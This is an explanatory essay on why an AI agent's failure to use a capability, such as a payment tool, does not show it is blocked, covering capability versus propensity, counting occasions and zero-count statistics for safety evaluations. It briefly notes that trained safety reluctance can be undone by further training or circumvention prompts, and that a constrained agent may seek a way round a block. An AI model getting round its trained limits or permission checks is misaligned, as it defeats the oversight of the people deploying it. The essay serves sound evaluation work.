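# Why an AI agent's non-use of a capability does not show that it is technically constrained

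## What it means for an agent to leave a capability unused

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or buying something online, with little human help. People who run agents or test them for safety often have to judge what an agent can do from a record of what it has done. An agent that has had a capability available for weeks without using it may still be able to use it, although people commonly conclude that it can't or that something is stopping it. An agent can leave a capability unused for several reasons, some of which disappear as soon as its circumstances change.

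The word "agent" has no standard definition (Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers have described and measured the idea). But most agents now in use share a basic design, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises as model plus harness. The model is a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own, and the harness is the ordinary software around it. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, the model receives the outcome as new input, and the cycle repeats.

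A language model by itself only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are functions that the harness can run, such as a web search or a bank transfer. The harness gives the model a short description of each tool. To make a payment, the model writes a tool call containing the tool's name and details such as the payee, amount and reference. The harness passes the call to the bank's server and returns the server's response to the model as text. A permission is a setting that lets a particular agent perform a particular action, and the server rejects any call made without the required permission. Some harnesses also hold a call until a person approves it. The activity log, which Reid and colleagues call the trace, stores the agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and results in order.

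### A month without a payment

A hypothetical office agent at a mid-sized company sorts mail, files documents, books meetings and answers routine questions. The company has also given it a payment tool. This is not unusual, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists online purchases among the tasks that Manus AI, a popular agent, automates. Over 30 days the office agent completes 4,000 tasks, and its log contains no payments. The 30 days are the observation period, the span over which the company recorded the agent's actions. The absence of payments is a null result, which means that the event being looked for does not appear in the record.

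At least six explanations fit this log.

The agent may lack the capability. A capability is what a system can do reliably when someone assigns it the task and it has the means. Perhaps this agent mixes up suppliers or cannot fill in the payment details correctly. An agent can have a payment tool and still get every payment wrong, although the vocabulary can suggest that having the tool is enough. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026), a paper on software design, uses "invocable capability" for a self-contained function that an agent can call, and the payment tool is such a function.

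An agent may leave a capability unused because a technical constraint stops it, meaning that something outside the agent's own choice makes the action fail. For example, a bank may reject the agent's credentials, or the harness may leave a payment tool off the list the model receives.

The agent may have had no occasion to pay. An occasion requires that the payment tool is available, that the agent has information showing this, and that a payment would help with the task. A month of filing and scheduling might include very few such occasions, or none.

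It may have had occasions but no reason to take them. If forwarding an invoice to the accounts department finishes the task just as well and with fewer steps, the agent can take that route every time. (Words like "reason" and "try" describe patterns in an agent's behaviour. Reid and colleagues use "plan" in the same spirit, without implying that anything like human thought lies behind it.)

An agent may leave a payment tool unused because the company's standing instructions leave payments to staff, or because the developer trained the model to avoid moving money on its own. Neither is a technical constraint, because the tool would still work if the agent called it.

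The agent may also have made a payment that doesn't appear in the log. The log might cover only one of two routes to the bank, or lose entries when the server is busy.

The log looks the same in all six cases. The differences appear when somebody changes the agent's circumstances.

| Explanation | Task: give it one that needs a payment | Incentive: make paying clearly worthwhile | Instruction: tell it to pay | Permission: open all the access a payment needs |
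|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the capability | Attempts fail, or none appear | Attempts fail, or none appear | Attempts fail | No change |
| A technical constraint stops it | Attempts fail, or none appear | Attempts fail; the agent may look for a way round | Attempts fail | Payments begin |
| It had no occasion | Payments begin | No change while there is nothing to pay | A general instruction changes nothing; an order to pay a particular bill creates an occasion | No change |
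| It had no reason | Payments begin if the new task has no easier route | Payments begin | Payments begin | No change |
| An instruction or training holds it back | No change, unless the rule leaves out the new task | Uncertain; depends on how firm the reluctance is | Payments begin if only an instruction stood in the way; a trained reluctance may persist | No change |
| It paid and the record missed it | The agent pays; the log still shows nothing | The agent pays; the log still shows nothing | The agent pays; the log still shows nothing | No change |

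Each row assumes that only one explanation applies, but in real cases several can apply at once. If the agent had nothing to pay and the bank would have refused the payment anyway, granting permission alone changes nothing because there is still no bill. An observer might then wrongly rule out the constraint. Giving the agent a task that includes a bill also changes nothing on its own, because the bank still refuses the call. The agent makes a payment only after both changes. An observer can therefore learn much more from a payment that follows a single change than from a continued absence of payments.

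Incapacity and constraint, the two explanations people consider first, differ clearly only in the last column. Observing the agent under its current permissions is not enough to fill in that column. The last row requires checking the bank statement, because reading more logs will not help.

### What the word "can" commits one to

Every cell in the table describes something that did not happen during the 30 days. In general, saying that a thing can do X is a claim about what would happen under certain conditions, which may never have occurred. A fire extinguisher that has hung on a wall for ten years can put out a fire. The fact that it was never used is not evidence for or against that, because there was no fire.

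In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They adapt this conditional approach from philosophers, who have used it to analyse human abilities since the early twentieth century. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted their definition.

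The precise version takes some building. One has to decide what counts as success. For the office agent this could be a stack of invoices with the correct payee and amount for each. One also has to fix the background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt, the available tools and the method for sampling the model's output. A simple analysis would then be that a model can pay invoices if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably pays them correctly. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners work with something like this. They reject it because it lets in successes that come about by coincidence. Tell a model to answer 57 whatever comes next, then ask it for the sum of 23 and 34. It gives the right answer without adding anything. They therefore build in a condition, which in slightly simplified form gives:

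A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X.

The difficult part is "being directed at X", which stands in for "trying". A person who tries to pay a bill intends to pay it, but Harding and Sharadin do not want to assume that a language model has intentions. They instead ask which explanation best predicts how the output would change if the input changed. If the model is directed at X, its output should change when something that matters to X changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details do. In the addition example, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but writing "plus" for the plus sign should not. Similarly, an agent that is trying to pay an invoice should send a different amount when the total changes, but not when only the letterhead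 does. An agent that responds to all the right details but always puts the account number in the wrong field is still trying to pay, even though it fails.

Harding and Sharadin admit that the test is rough. Some tasks have hardly any irrelevant detail to alter. In translation, for example, almost any change to the text matters. Evaluators also cannot use behaviour to distinguish two aims that would lead to identical outputs in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that in such cases an evaluator may have to examine the model's internal computation.

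Even in this rough form, the analysis shows how little the office log contains. Harding and Sharadin's procedure for testing a capability discards every output on which the model was not trying and judges the model on the rest. They warn against drawing conclusions where a model tries on only a narrow range of inputs. If the office agent never tried to pay, all 4,000 tasks go into the discard pile, and there is nothing left on which it could have succeeded or failed. (Failed payment calls in the log would be another matter, since those are attempts.)

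Under the definition, an agent has a capability if it would succeed reliably under at least one set of background conditions. Denying the capability therefore means claiming that the agent would not succeed reliably under any set. Thirty days in one office, with one set of instructions and tools, cover very few of the possible conditions.

The conditional analysis has a well-known problem with systems that would succeed if they tried but cannot try. Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt could get it to try to produce any. It seems natural to say that the training removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. One repair they mention is to ask whether the model could take some other action that would lead to X if it tried that action. The case matters for the table because it means that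 training against payments could, at the extreme, amount to a lack of capability. But that would require a model that never tries to make a payment under any prompt, including prompts written to break its training, and a month of filing without any payments is no evidence of that.

A constraint, unlike non-use, can take an ability away from a deployed system while the model keeps it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter, software outside the model that blocks every harmful output before a user can see it. The model and filter together cannot produce such outputs, though the model alone still can. The filter "masks" the ability, much as thick bubble wrap around a vase masks a person's ability to break it. Similarly, if the bank refuses every call from the office agent, the model can still pay invoices, but the agent as the company has deployed it cannot. A report that "the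 agent cannot pay" should therefore specify whether "the agent" refers to the model or the deployed system.

What counts as part of an AI system is partly a matter of choice. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by an international group of AI scientists, notes that an external filter can be treated as part of the system or as a control placed on it. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), warns that results for agents may depend heavily on the tools, memory and other software around the model, and says evaluators should document them.

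### Doubting success and trusting failure

Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating, or knows the material but does badly because of panic.

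Millière and Rathkopf argue that people apply this distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction. Critics ask whether a model that does well memorised the answers or found a shortcut, but they take poor results at face value and conclude that the model lacks the competence. Psychologists who study humans question both kinds of result. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the neglected mistake of assuming that a failure always shows missing competence, when something unrelated to the competence may have caused it. They suspect the habit comes from a respectable wish to avoid attributing human qualities to machines too easily.

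Researchers compared people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a subject many words earlier, and the people did better. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave the models a prompt with a few examples, they matched or beat the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The models' competence had not changed between the two studies, so their weaker performance in the first did not show that they lacked the ability.

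Another of their cases, the mirror test, is closer to that of the office agent. An experimenter marks an animal's body and watches whether the animal uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal may fail because it does not care about the mark, and its indifference is not evidence about whether it recognises itself. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that an agent can also fail because the task is ambiguous or the harness is broken.

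There is good reason to doubt a language model's successes, because it has processed so much text that a correct answer may be remembered. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which GPT-4 turned out to have largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs that a researcher might use to test its causal reasoning. But the possibility of memorisation gives no reason to treat a model's failures as evidence that it lacks an ability. A sceptic can fairly refuse to credit the office agent with the ability to pay until somebody demonstrates it, but the log supports only the claim that nobody has shown the agent can pay, not the stronger claim that it cannot.

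The office agent has never attempted a payment, so its empty log is weaker evidence about its competence than a bad test score would be. A failed payment would at least show an attempt under known conditions.

### Why the right explanation matters

Suppose the office agent can pay bills, nothing blocks it from doing so, and bills do come up. The log then reflects its propensity, which is how likely a system is to do something it can do, in given circumstances. Researchers increasingly measure capability and propensity separately. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), for instance, contrasts what models can do with what they tend to choose. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, under the European Union's code of practice AI developers should examine a model's propensities and "affordances", roughly the opportunities its setting gives it, as well as its capabilities.

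Many existing tests mix up capability and propensity, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In their example, a system must choose the pot with more money. The red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101. A system with even a slight preference for red will fail, though it may be able to compare the two numbers. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the same system can succeed, because only a much stronger preference for red would make it choose wrongly.

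Romero-Alvarado and colleagues express the difference mathematically. For capabilities they use a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the odds improve as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so more capability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

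P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A is a scaling factor. The curve is hill-shaped because too little or too much of the tendency makes the outcome worse. For example, reluctance to spend money might help the office agent handle suspicious invoices but hinder it with overdue ones. In experiments on six families of language models, estimates of capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either alone.

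A technical constraint does not depend on what the office agent is inclined to do, so pressure to act does not remove it. If the bank refuses the agent's calls, and a supplier then threatens to cut off the company's internet unless somebody pays today, the bank still refuses. The constraint holds until a person changes the permission or the agent finds another route to the money. A disinclination may not hold under the same pressure. An agent that could pay invoices but always forwarded them to the accounts department might pay this one itself, because forwarding it would no longer get the task done in time. Experiments on incentives can test how readily agents respond to such pressure, and the results may differ between models.

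Trained reluctance can also be fragile. Harding and Sharadin argue that the usual safety training changes how often a model tries to do something harmful but, for most capabilities, not whether it would succeed if it tried. They cite 2023 work in which a little further training undid the effect, and they point to prompts that get around it.

According to Reid and colleagues, an agent's propensities depend on the conditions in which it is deployed. In open settings such as the public internet, those conditions keep changing, so findings from past behaviour become outdated. The less a company knows about the conditions its agent will meet, they argue, the more it has to rely on testing what the agent is capable of.

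The company in the example could misread its log in more than one way. If the agent could make payments but was disinclined to, the company may conclude that it can't, see no need for a spending limit, and then hand it a backlog of overdue bills. If the bank was rejecting the agent's calls, the company may mistake the lack of payments for good judgement, copy the agent to a branch office where the bank accepts its calls, and expect the same restraint there. If the agent had nothing to pay for 30 days, the log doesn't show how it will handle the first invoice to arrive on day 31.

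## Counting the occasions on which the agent could have used it

The office agent completed 4,000 tasks in 30 days without making a payment. To judge what the missing payments mean, we need to know how many occasions the agent had to make one, because the rate of use is the number of uses divided by the number of occasions. The task count doesn't help much because most of the work gave the agent no occasion to make a payment, and neither does the 30-day period, which is only how long the company kept a record.

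Suppose two companies' agents each complete 4,000 tasks without making a payment. One agent sorts supplier mail and leaves 1,000 invoices unpaid that it could have paid. The other only books meeting rooms. The number of payments per task is zero for both agents, although the first company has learned a good deal about how its agent treats invoices and the second has learned nothing about how its agent would treat them.

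### From 4,000 tasks to 60 occasions

To find the occasions, the company starts with the whole log and keeps only the tasks that meet four conditions.

A task counts as an occasion only if the capability was available to the agent. For the office agent, this means that the harness included the payment tool in the list it gave the model for that task. Settings change and servers go down, so the list is worth checking for each task. Whether the bank would have accepted the payment should not affect the count. If the agent had tried to pay and the bank had refused, the log would still contain the call and the refusal. Counting only the tasks in which a payment would have gone through would also require knowing already whether a technical constraint exists, which is part of what the company is trying to find out.

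Using the capability also has to advance the task. For payments, this usually means the task involves an unpaid bill that the company owes. An invoice that the agent forwarded to the accounts department still counts, because paying does not have to be the best or easiest way forward.

An occasion counts only if the text the model received included both the tool's description and the facts that made the tool useful. If the harness passes on the body of an email but drops the attached invoice, the model has no information about the bill.

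Finally, an invoice counts as an occasion only if it was still unpaid when the agent opened the email. To check this, the company has to compare the payment times on its bank statement with the times in the log. If an employee paid an invoice at nine and the agent opened the email at ten, the agent had no occasion to pay it, but if the agent forwarded the invoice at ten and the employee paid it at eleven, the agent did have one.

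In the example, the payment tool was on the list for every task. Only 200 tasks involved an unpaid invoice, and the agent received the full text of each one. In 140 of those, an employee paid the invoice before the agent got to the task.

| Condition | Record to check | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Activity log | 4,000 |
| The payment tool was within reach | Tool list sent with each task | 4,000 |
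| A payment would have advanced the task | Mail and invoices | 200 |
| The agent knew about the tool and the bill | Text the model received | 200 |
| No person paid first | Times on the bank statement | 60 |

The 60 remaining occasions are 1.5% of the tasks, or about two a day. Zero uses in 60 occasions is compatible with a much higher rate of use than zero uses in 4,000.

Before counting, the company should decide how to treat repeated requests and standing instructions. A supplier who sends an invoice and then two reminders may generate three tasks. Counting them as three occasions would exaggerate the evidence, because an agent that passes over the invoice will probably pass over the reminders for the same reason. It is safer to count invoices than messages. (In the example, each of the 200 tasks has its own invoice.) An occasion still counts if the agent had a standing instruction to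 leave payments to staff, but the company should note which occasions fell under that instruction, because it may explain all of the non-use.

### What people leave for deployed agents to do

The 140 invoices that employees paid are invented, but people also do much of the work around real agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives some idea of how much. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. It also uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Privacy rules kept them from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude classify it.

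About half of the sampled tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. In 73% of the calls, a human appeared to be involved in some way. This figure is probably an overestimate, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

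The 0.8% figure does not show that agents hold back from irreversible actions, because the sample contains only calls that agents made and so omits any irreversible action that an agent could have taken but did not. The researchers also could not reliably link separate calls into sessions, which they would need to do to see what each agent was working on. Much of the work was programming, where people can usually reverse an edit, so the figure may be low mostly because agents had few occasions to take irreversible actions.

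The Claude Code data helps explain why occasions disappear. The researchers examined 500,000 completed turns, each running from when Claude starts work to when it stops, and 500,000 human interruptions. In 12% of the cases where Claude stopped on its own, it did so to ask for missing credentials or access. In 7% of the interruptions, people stepped in because they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. Anyone who sees that a coding agent never deploys software should therefore check whether its users always do that part.

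Approval differs from taking over because an agent that asks for permission has already tried to act. The occasion therefore counts, and a good log records the attempt. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The researchers think users move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings, since Claude Code asked for approval by default.

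### Whether short runs mean limited ability

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the tool and given it more ambitious work. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

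Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human nearly five hours. By comparison, only one in a thousand turns in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR tests models in an idealised setting, where nobody interrupts and mistakes have no real consequences, whereas Claude Code often pauses to ask its user something. The five-hour figure also measures difficulty, by how long a human would need, while the 42 minutes are elapsed time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same point and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the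 tasks they complete, so a turn of 42 minutes could contain several hours of human work. The five-hour figure is also quite uncertain. When METR (2026) recalculated it in January with more tasks, the estimate rose from 289 to 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729.

The smooth growth is decent evidence that something other than the model was limiting the length of turns, but it does not show how much more the model could have done. The 45-second median does not show much about ability either, because a user who asks for a small correction gives the agent no occasion for an hour of independent work.

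Another explanation for the gap between tests and practice is that benchmarks overstate what agents can do with messy real work. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and their rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. These figures include failures on work that people had handed over, so they are much better evidence of the agents' limits than a lack of long runs would be. Both explanations could be right, since agents may fail at many of the long tasks they are given and seldom be given others that they could do.

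Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise in success may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

Newer figures suggest that people have been giving agents more occasions to use their capabilities. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). The share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew almost tenfold over the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. That month, the company began replacing the prompts on most of its paid plans with an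 automated check that blocks only risky actions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made around 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Whether an agent has occasion to use a particular capability may therefore depend largely on its users' habits. If the employees in the example stopped paying invoices themselves, the office agent would have 200 occasions a month instead of 60 from the same inbox.

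### Occasions that the agent overlooks

An agent can fail to notice an occasion to use a capability. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) manually reviewed 900 traces from three models, each of which attempted ten kinds of task 30 times. In every run the agent had 29 tools, including one for running Python code. Roig found that models often inferred an answer from the text in front of them when a tool would have given a reliable result.

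One task asked for the number of customers in a data file and their exact average age, which a few lines of Python can compute. DeepSeek V3.1 used Python in all 30 runs and succeeded every time. Granite 4 Small, a much smaller IBM model, never used Python on this task. It read through the file and guessed the figures, which Roig calls the "eye-ball" approach, and failed all 30 times.

Each of those 30 runs counts as an occasion to use Python, because the tool was on the list, it would have helped, and nobody else did the work. Granite never used it in those runs, but that does not show that it could not. On two harder versions of the task, it wrote a working program and got the right answer in three out of 60 runs. Several other attempts failed because of errors in the code, and in one run the model confirmed with a one-line test program that the tool worked and then went back to guessing.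 Granite seems to have been both weak at using the tool and slow to turn to it.

A hint can help separate the two problems. In another task, Granite had to query a database whose column names it did not know. It had a tool for looking them up, but it kept guessing the names and succeeded in only 13 of 30 runs. When the instructions told it to begin with the lookup tool, it succeeded in all 30, so it had been able to use the tool all along.

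The models in Roig's study date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, but newer models also overlook things. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, studied "skills", which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work. The model is shown the name and a short description of every skill, and it opens the full file if the skill seems relevant. They gave three models tasks and the skills those tasks needed, then added unrelated skills. The agents opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when there were no extra ones. With 1,000 extra skills, they opened 27.4%, and in about half of all runs they opened none.

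The agents could still recognise most of the relevant skills. When Liu and colleagues showed the same models the same long list and asked them only to choose skills, without doing the task, the models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones. In a smaller test, hiding the text of the irrelevant entries while keeping them at roughly their original length restored most of the lost use, so the length of the list was not the main problem. The descriptions of the other skills seem to have distracted the models while they worked on the task.

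A company that looks only at whether tasks got done may not notice that its agent has stopped using a skill. In a check on 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the relevant skills when there were no extra skills and 30.9% when there were 1,000 extra ones. Yet it often completed the task without the relevant skill, and its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

The count should include occasions on which the agent overlooked the capability. Excluding them would leave mostly occasions on which the agent used or considered it, making the rate of use too high. They should have a separate label, though, because they have a different remedy. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) includes two suitable labels in its classification of agent failures. "No tool used" means the agent never identified a tool for the job, and "tool not used" means it identified the right one but did not call it. One of the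 traces Roig read falls into the second group, since the model wrote a Python program but never sent it to the tool.

The company could sort its 60 occasions in the same way by reading the agent's intermediate reasoning. If the agent never mentions paying, a clearer tool description might be enough to get it to start. If it mentions the payment tool and then forwards the invoice, it probably noticed the option and chose not to use it. The sorting will be imperfect because the written reasoning may not include everything that affects the agent's output.

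### When the log does not show the occasions

Many logs are too large to read in full or leave out something the count needs. In those cases, the company can label a sample of tasks. Suppose it draws 400 of the 4,000 tasks at random, checks each against the four conditions and finds six occasions. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 60 for the month, but because the sample contains only six occasions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to about 130. Random sampling is inefficient when occasions are this rare, so it is usually better to search the log for words such as "invoice" and "amount due", label everything the search finds, and then sample the remaining tasks to estimate how many occasions the search missed.

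An AI model can do some of the labelling, but its labels need checking. Roig first had several models analyse the traces, and they produced convincing patterns that often did not hold up when the researchers checked them. Anthropic had better results with a narrower question. A model sorted coding sessions by type of work, and the researchers compared its labels with automatic records of whether any code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions it had labelled as writing or modifying code did contain code changes. "Did this task involve an unpaid invoice?" is similarly narrow, and the company's accounts provide an independent check on the answers.

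If a labelling model marks human involvement where there was none, as Claude sometimes did in the February study, it will wrongly discard occasions on which the agent could have used the capability. The count will then be too low, and finding no uses will look like weaker evidence than it is. Counting occasions that never existed is more dangerous, because it makes the agent's record look more reassuring than it should. Where the labels are doubtful, the company can give both a strict count and a generous one.

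Researchers can also plant occasions, so that they know the number from the start. Anthropic used this design to test people who supervise agents. It recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Each tester therefore had one occasion to refuse a dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) did. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

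The company could do the same with its agent by sending it invoices from a test supplier and telling the staff not to pay them. Because timing mattered so much for the human testers, the company should spread the invoices over the month and over busy and quiet days. The invoices need to look ordinary, since an agent might treat an obvious test differently. Planting invoices shows how the agent responds from then on, but not how many occasions it had in a month that has already passed.

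The company may be unable to count the occasions, for example because it has deleted the mail or cannot access the records that show who paid what. It should then report that the agent made no payments in 4,000 tasks and that the number of occasions is unknown. If staff can confirm some occasions from memory or from paper invoices, the company can report a minimum, such as "no payments on at least 25 occasions". This is weaker than what a full count would support, but the company can defend it.

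## What a count of zero shows

The office agent had 60 occasions to make a payment and made none. An agent that never makes payments would produce this record, but one that occasionally does might also produce it by chance. For any assumed rate of payment, we can calculate the probability of seeing no payments in 60 occasions, and so work out which rates are plausible given the record.

### How often luck produces a clean record

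Let p be the agent's rate of use, so that the chance of no payment on any one occasion is 1 − p. If the occasions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds on another, the chance of no payment on any of n occasions is n such factors multiplied together:

P(no use in n occasions) = (1 − p)^n

An agent that pays on 1% of occasions, with 60 occasions a month, has a 0.99^60 or 55% chance of a month without payments, so that is the more likely result. Over the next 600 occasions, or about ten months, the chance of no payments falls to 0.24%, so the company would almost certainly see at least one.

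| True rate of use | Chance of no use in 60 occasions | In 600 | In 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 55% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 55% | 0.24% | Almost none |
| 5% | 4.6% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10% | 0.18% | Almost none | Almost none |

The same arithmetic applies to formal audits. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for auditing AI research agents that uses 96 runs and checks that a particular outcome occurs in none of them. If the outcome's true rate is 1%, it will still be absent from all 96 runs 38% of the time. A count of zero therefore limits how common the outcome can be, but does not show that it is impossible.

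### The highest rate the record leaves open

To find that limit, set the chance of a clean record to 5% and solve for p. The result is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 occasions, the upper bound is 4.9%. If the office agent's true rate of use were higher, the chance of recording no payments would have been less than 5%. Mistaking all 4,000 tasks for occasions would give a bound of 0.075%, which is 65 times lower and has no basis in the evidence.

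For mental arithmetic, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 60 occasions this gives 5%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The medical literature first discussed it in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* made it well known. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. With fewer cases the exact formula is better. For five cases, the shortcut gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

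The same formula gives the number of clean occasions needed to bring the bound below a chosen rate. It takes 59 for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At two occasions a day, the company would need about five months of clean records to get below 1% and more than four years to get below 0.1%.

The 95% describes the method used to compute the bound. If many companies computed bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rates. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this office agent's rate is below 4.9%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to false alarms from software that detects AI-written text, points out that the bound gives neither a probability for the true rate nor a prediction that future errors will be zero.

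The bound is not an estimate either, because even an agent that could never pay would get a bound of 4.9% after 60 occasions. Drug-safety staff meet this problem when a side effect is discovered only after a drug has gone on sale. Regulators advise them to work out its frequency from the original trials with the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the result can make a rare effect look more common than it is.

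Someone who wants a probability for the true rate needs a prior, a statement of how likely each rate seemed before the record was available. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that the prior should include whatever people already know, because priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers when the count is zero. For the office agent, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1.6% after 60 occasions without a payment. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "ignorant" prior, gives 0.8%. Over the next 60 occasions, the company would expect about one payment under the first prior and half a payment under the second. If it used the upper bound as its forecast, it would expect three. The paper warns that using upper bounds out of caution can lead to bad decisions when those figures go into further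 calculations.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the common saying. If an unblocked agent would probably have paid by now, the lack of payments is a reason to think that something is blocking it. *Missing data as data* treats this as a matter of degree. In its example, if 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, that is better evidence that the city has none than the same report from 10% of them.

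The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a record favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the record under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose the company's bank statement, which lists only payments that went through, shows none for the 60 occasions. If the bank blocks the agent, this result is certain. If the agent is unblocked and pays on 1% of occasions, the result has a 55% chance. The ratio is 1/0.55, so the statement favours "blocked" by 1.8 to 1. If the unblocked agent instead pays on 10% of occasions, the ratio is about 556 to 1.

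To get the odds that the agent is blocked, the company multiplies the ratio by the odds it would have given beforehand. If it thought "blocked" and "unblocked, pays 1% of the time" equally likely, it should now put the chance of a block at 65%. If the alternative was an agent that pays 10% of the time, the chance is 99.8%. The record is the same in both cases, and the figures differ only because they assume different payment rates for an unblocked agent. The company cannot learn that rate from a month without payments. It might learn it from a branch office where the same agent, with the same instructions and similar mail, does pay bills.

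A blocked agent and an unblocked agent that never chooses to pay are both certain to produce a clean statement. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 1, however many occasions the company adds. More clean occasions raise the odds of both explanations by the same factor against an agent that sometimes pays. If the company thought a block was twice as likely as a complete unwillingness to pay before the month began, it should still think so afterwards.

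The activity log also records calls that the bank refuses. An agent that tried to pay on 10% of occasions and was refused each time would have left about six refused calls in a month. The office agent's log has none, which is strong evidence against repeated attempts that the bank blocked. But the log cannot show whether the bank would have refused a call that the agent never made.

### What a clean safety test is worth

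Safety testers face the same question when a model gets through a set of hostile prompts without producing anything harmful. Some critics have concluded that such tests are nearly worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disagrees and calculates what they are worth. (Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its faults.)

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one, it produces harmful output at a worrying rate p. Under the other, its rate is half that, because developers often claim an improvement of this size. After n clean prompts, the likelihood ratio of the worrying rate to the lower one is:

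Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

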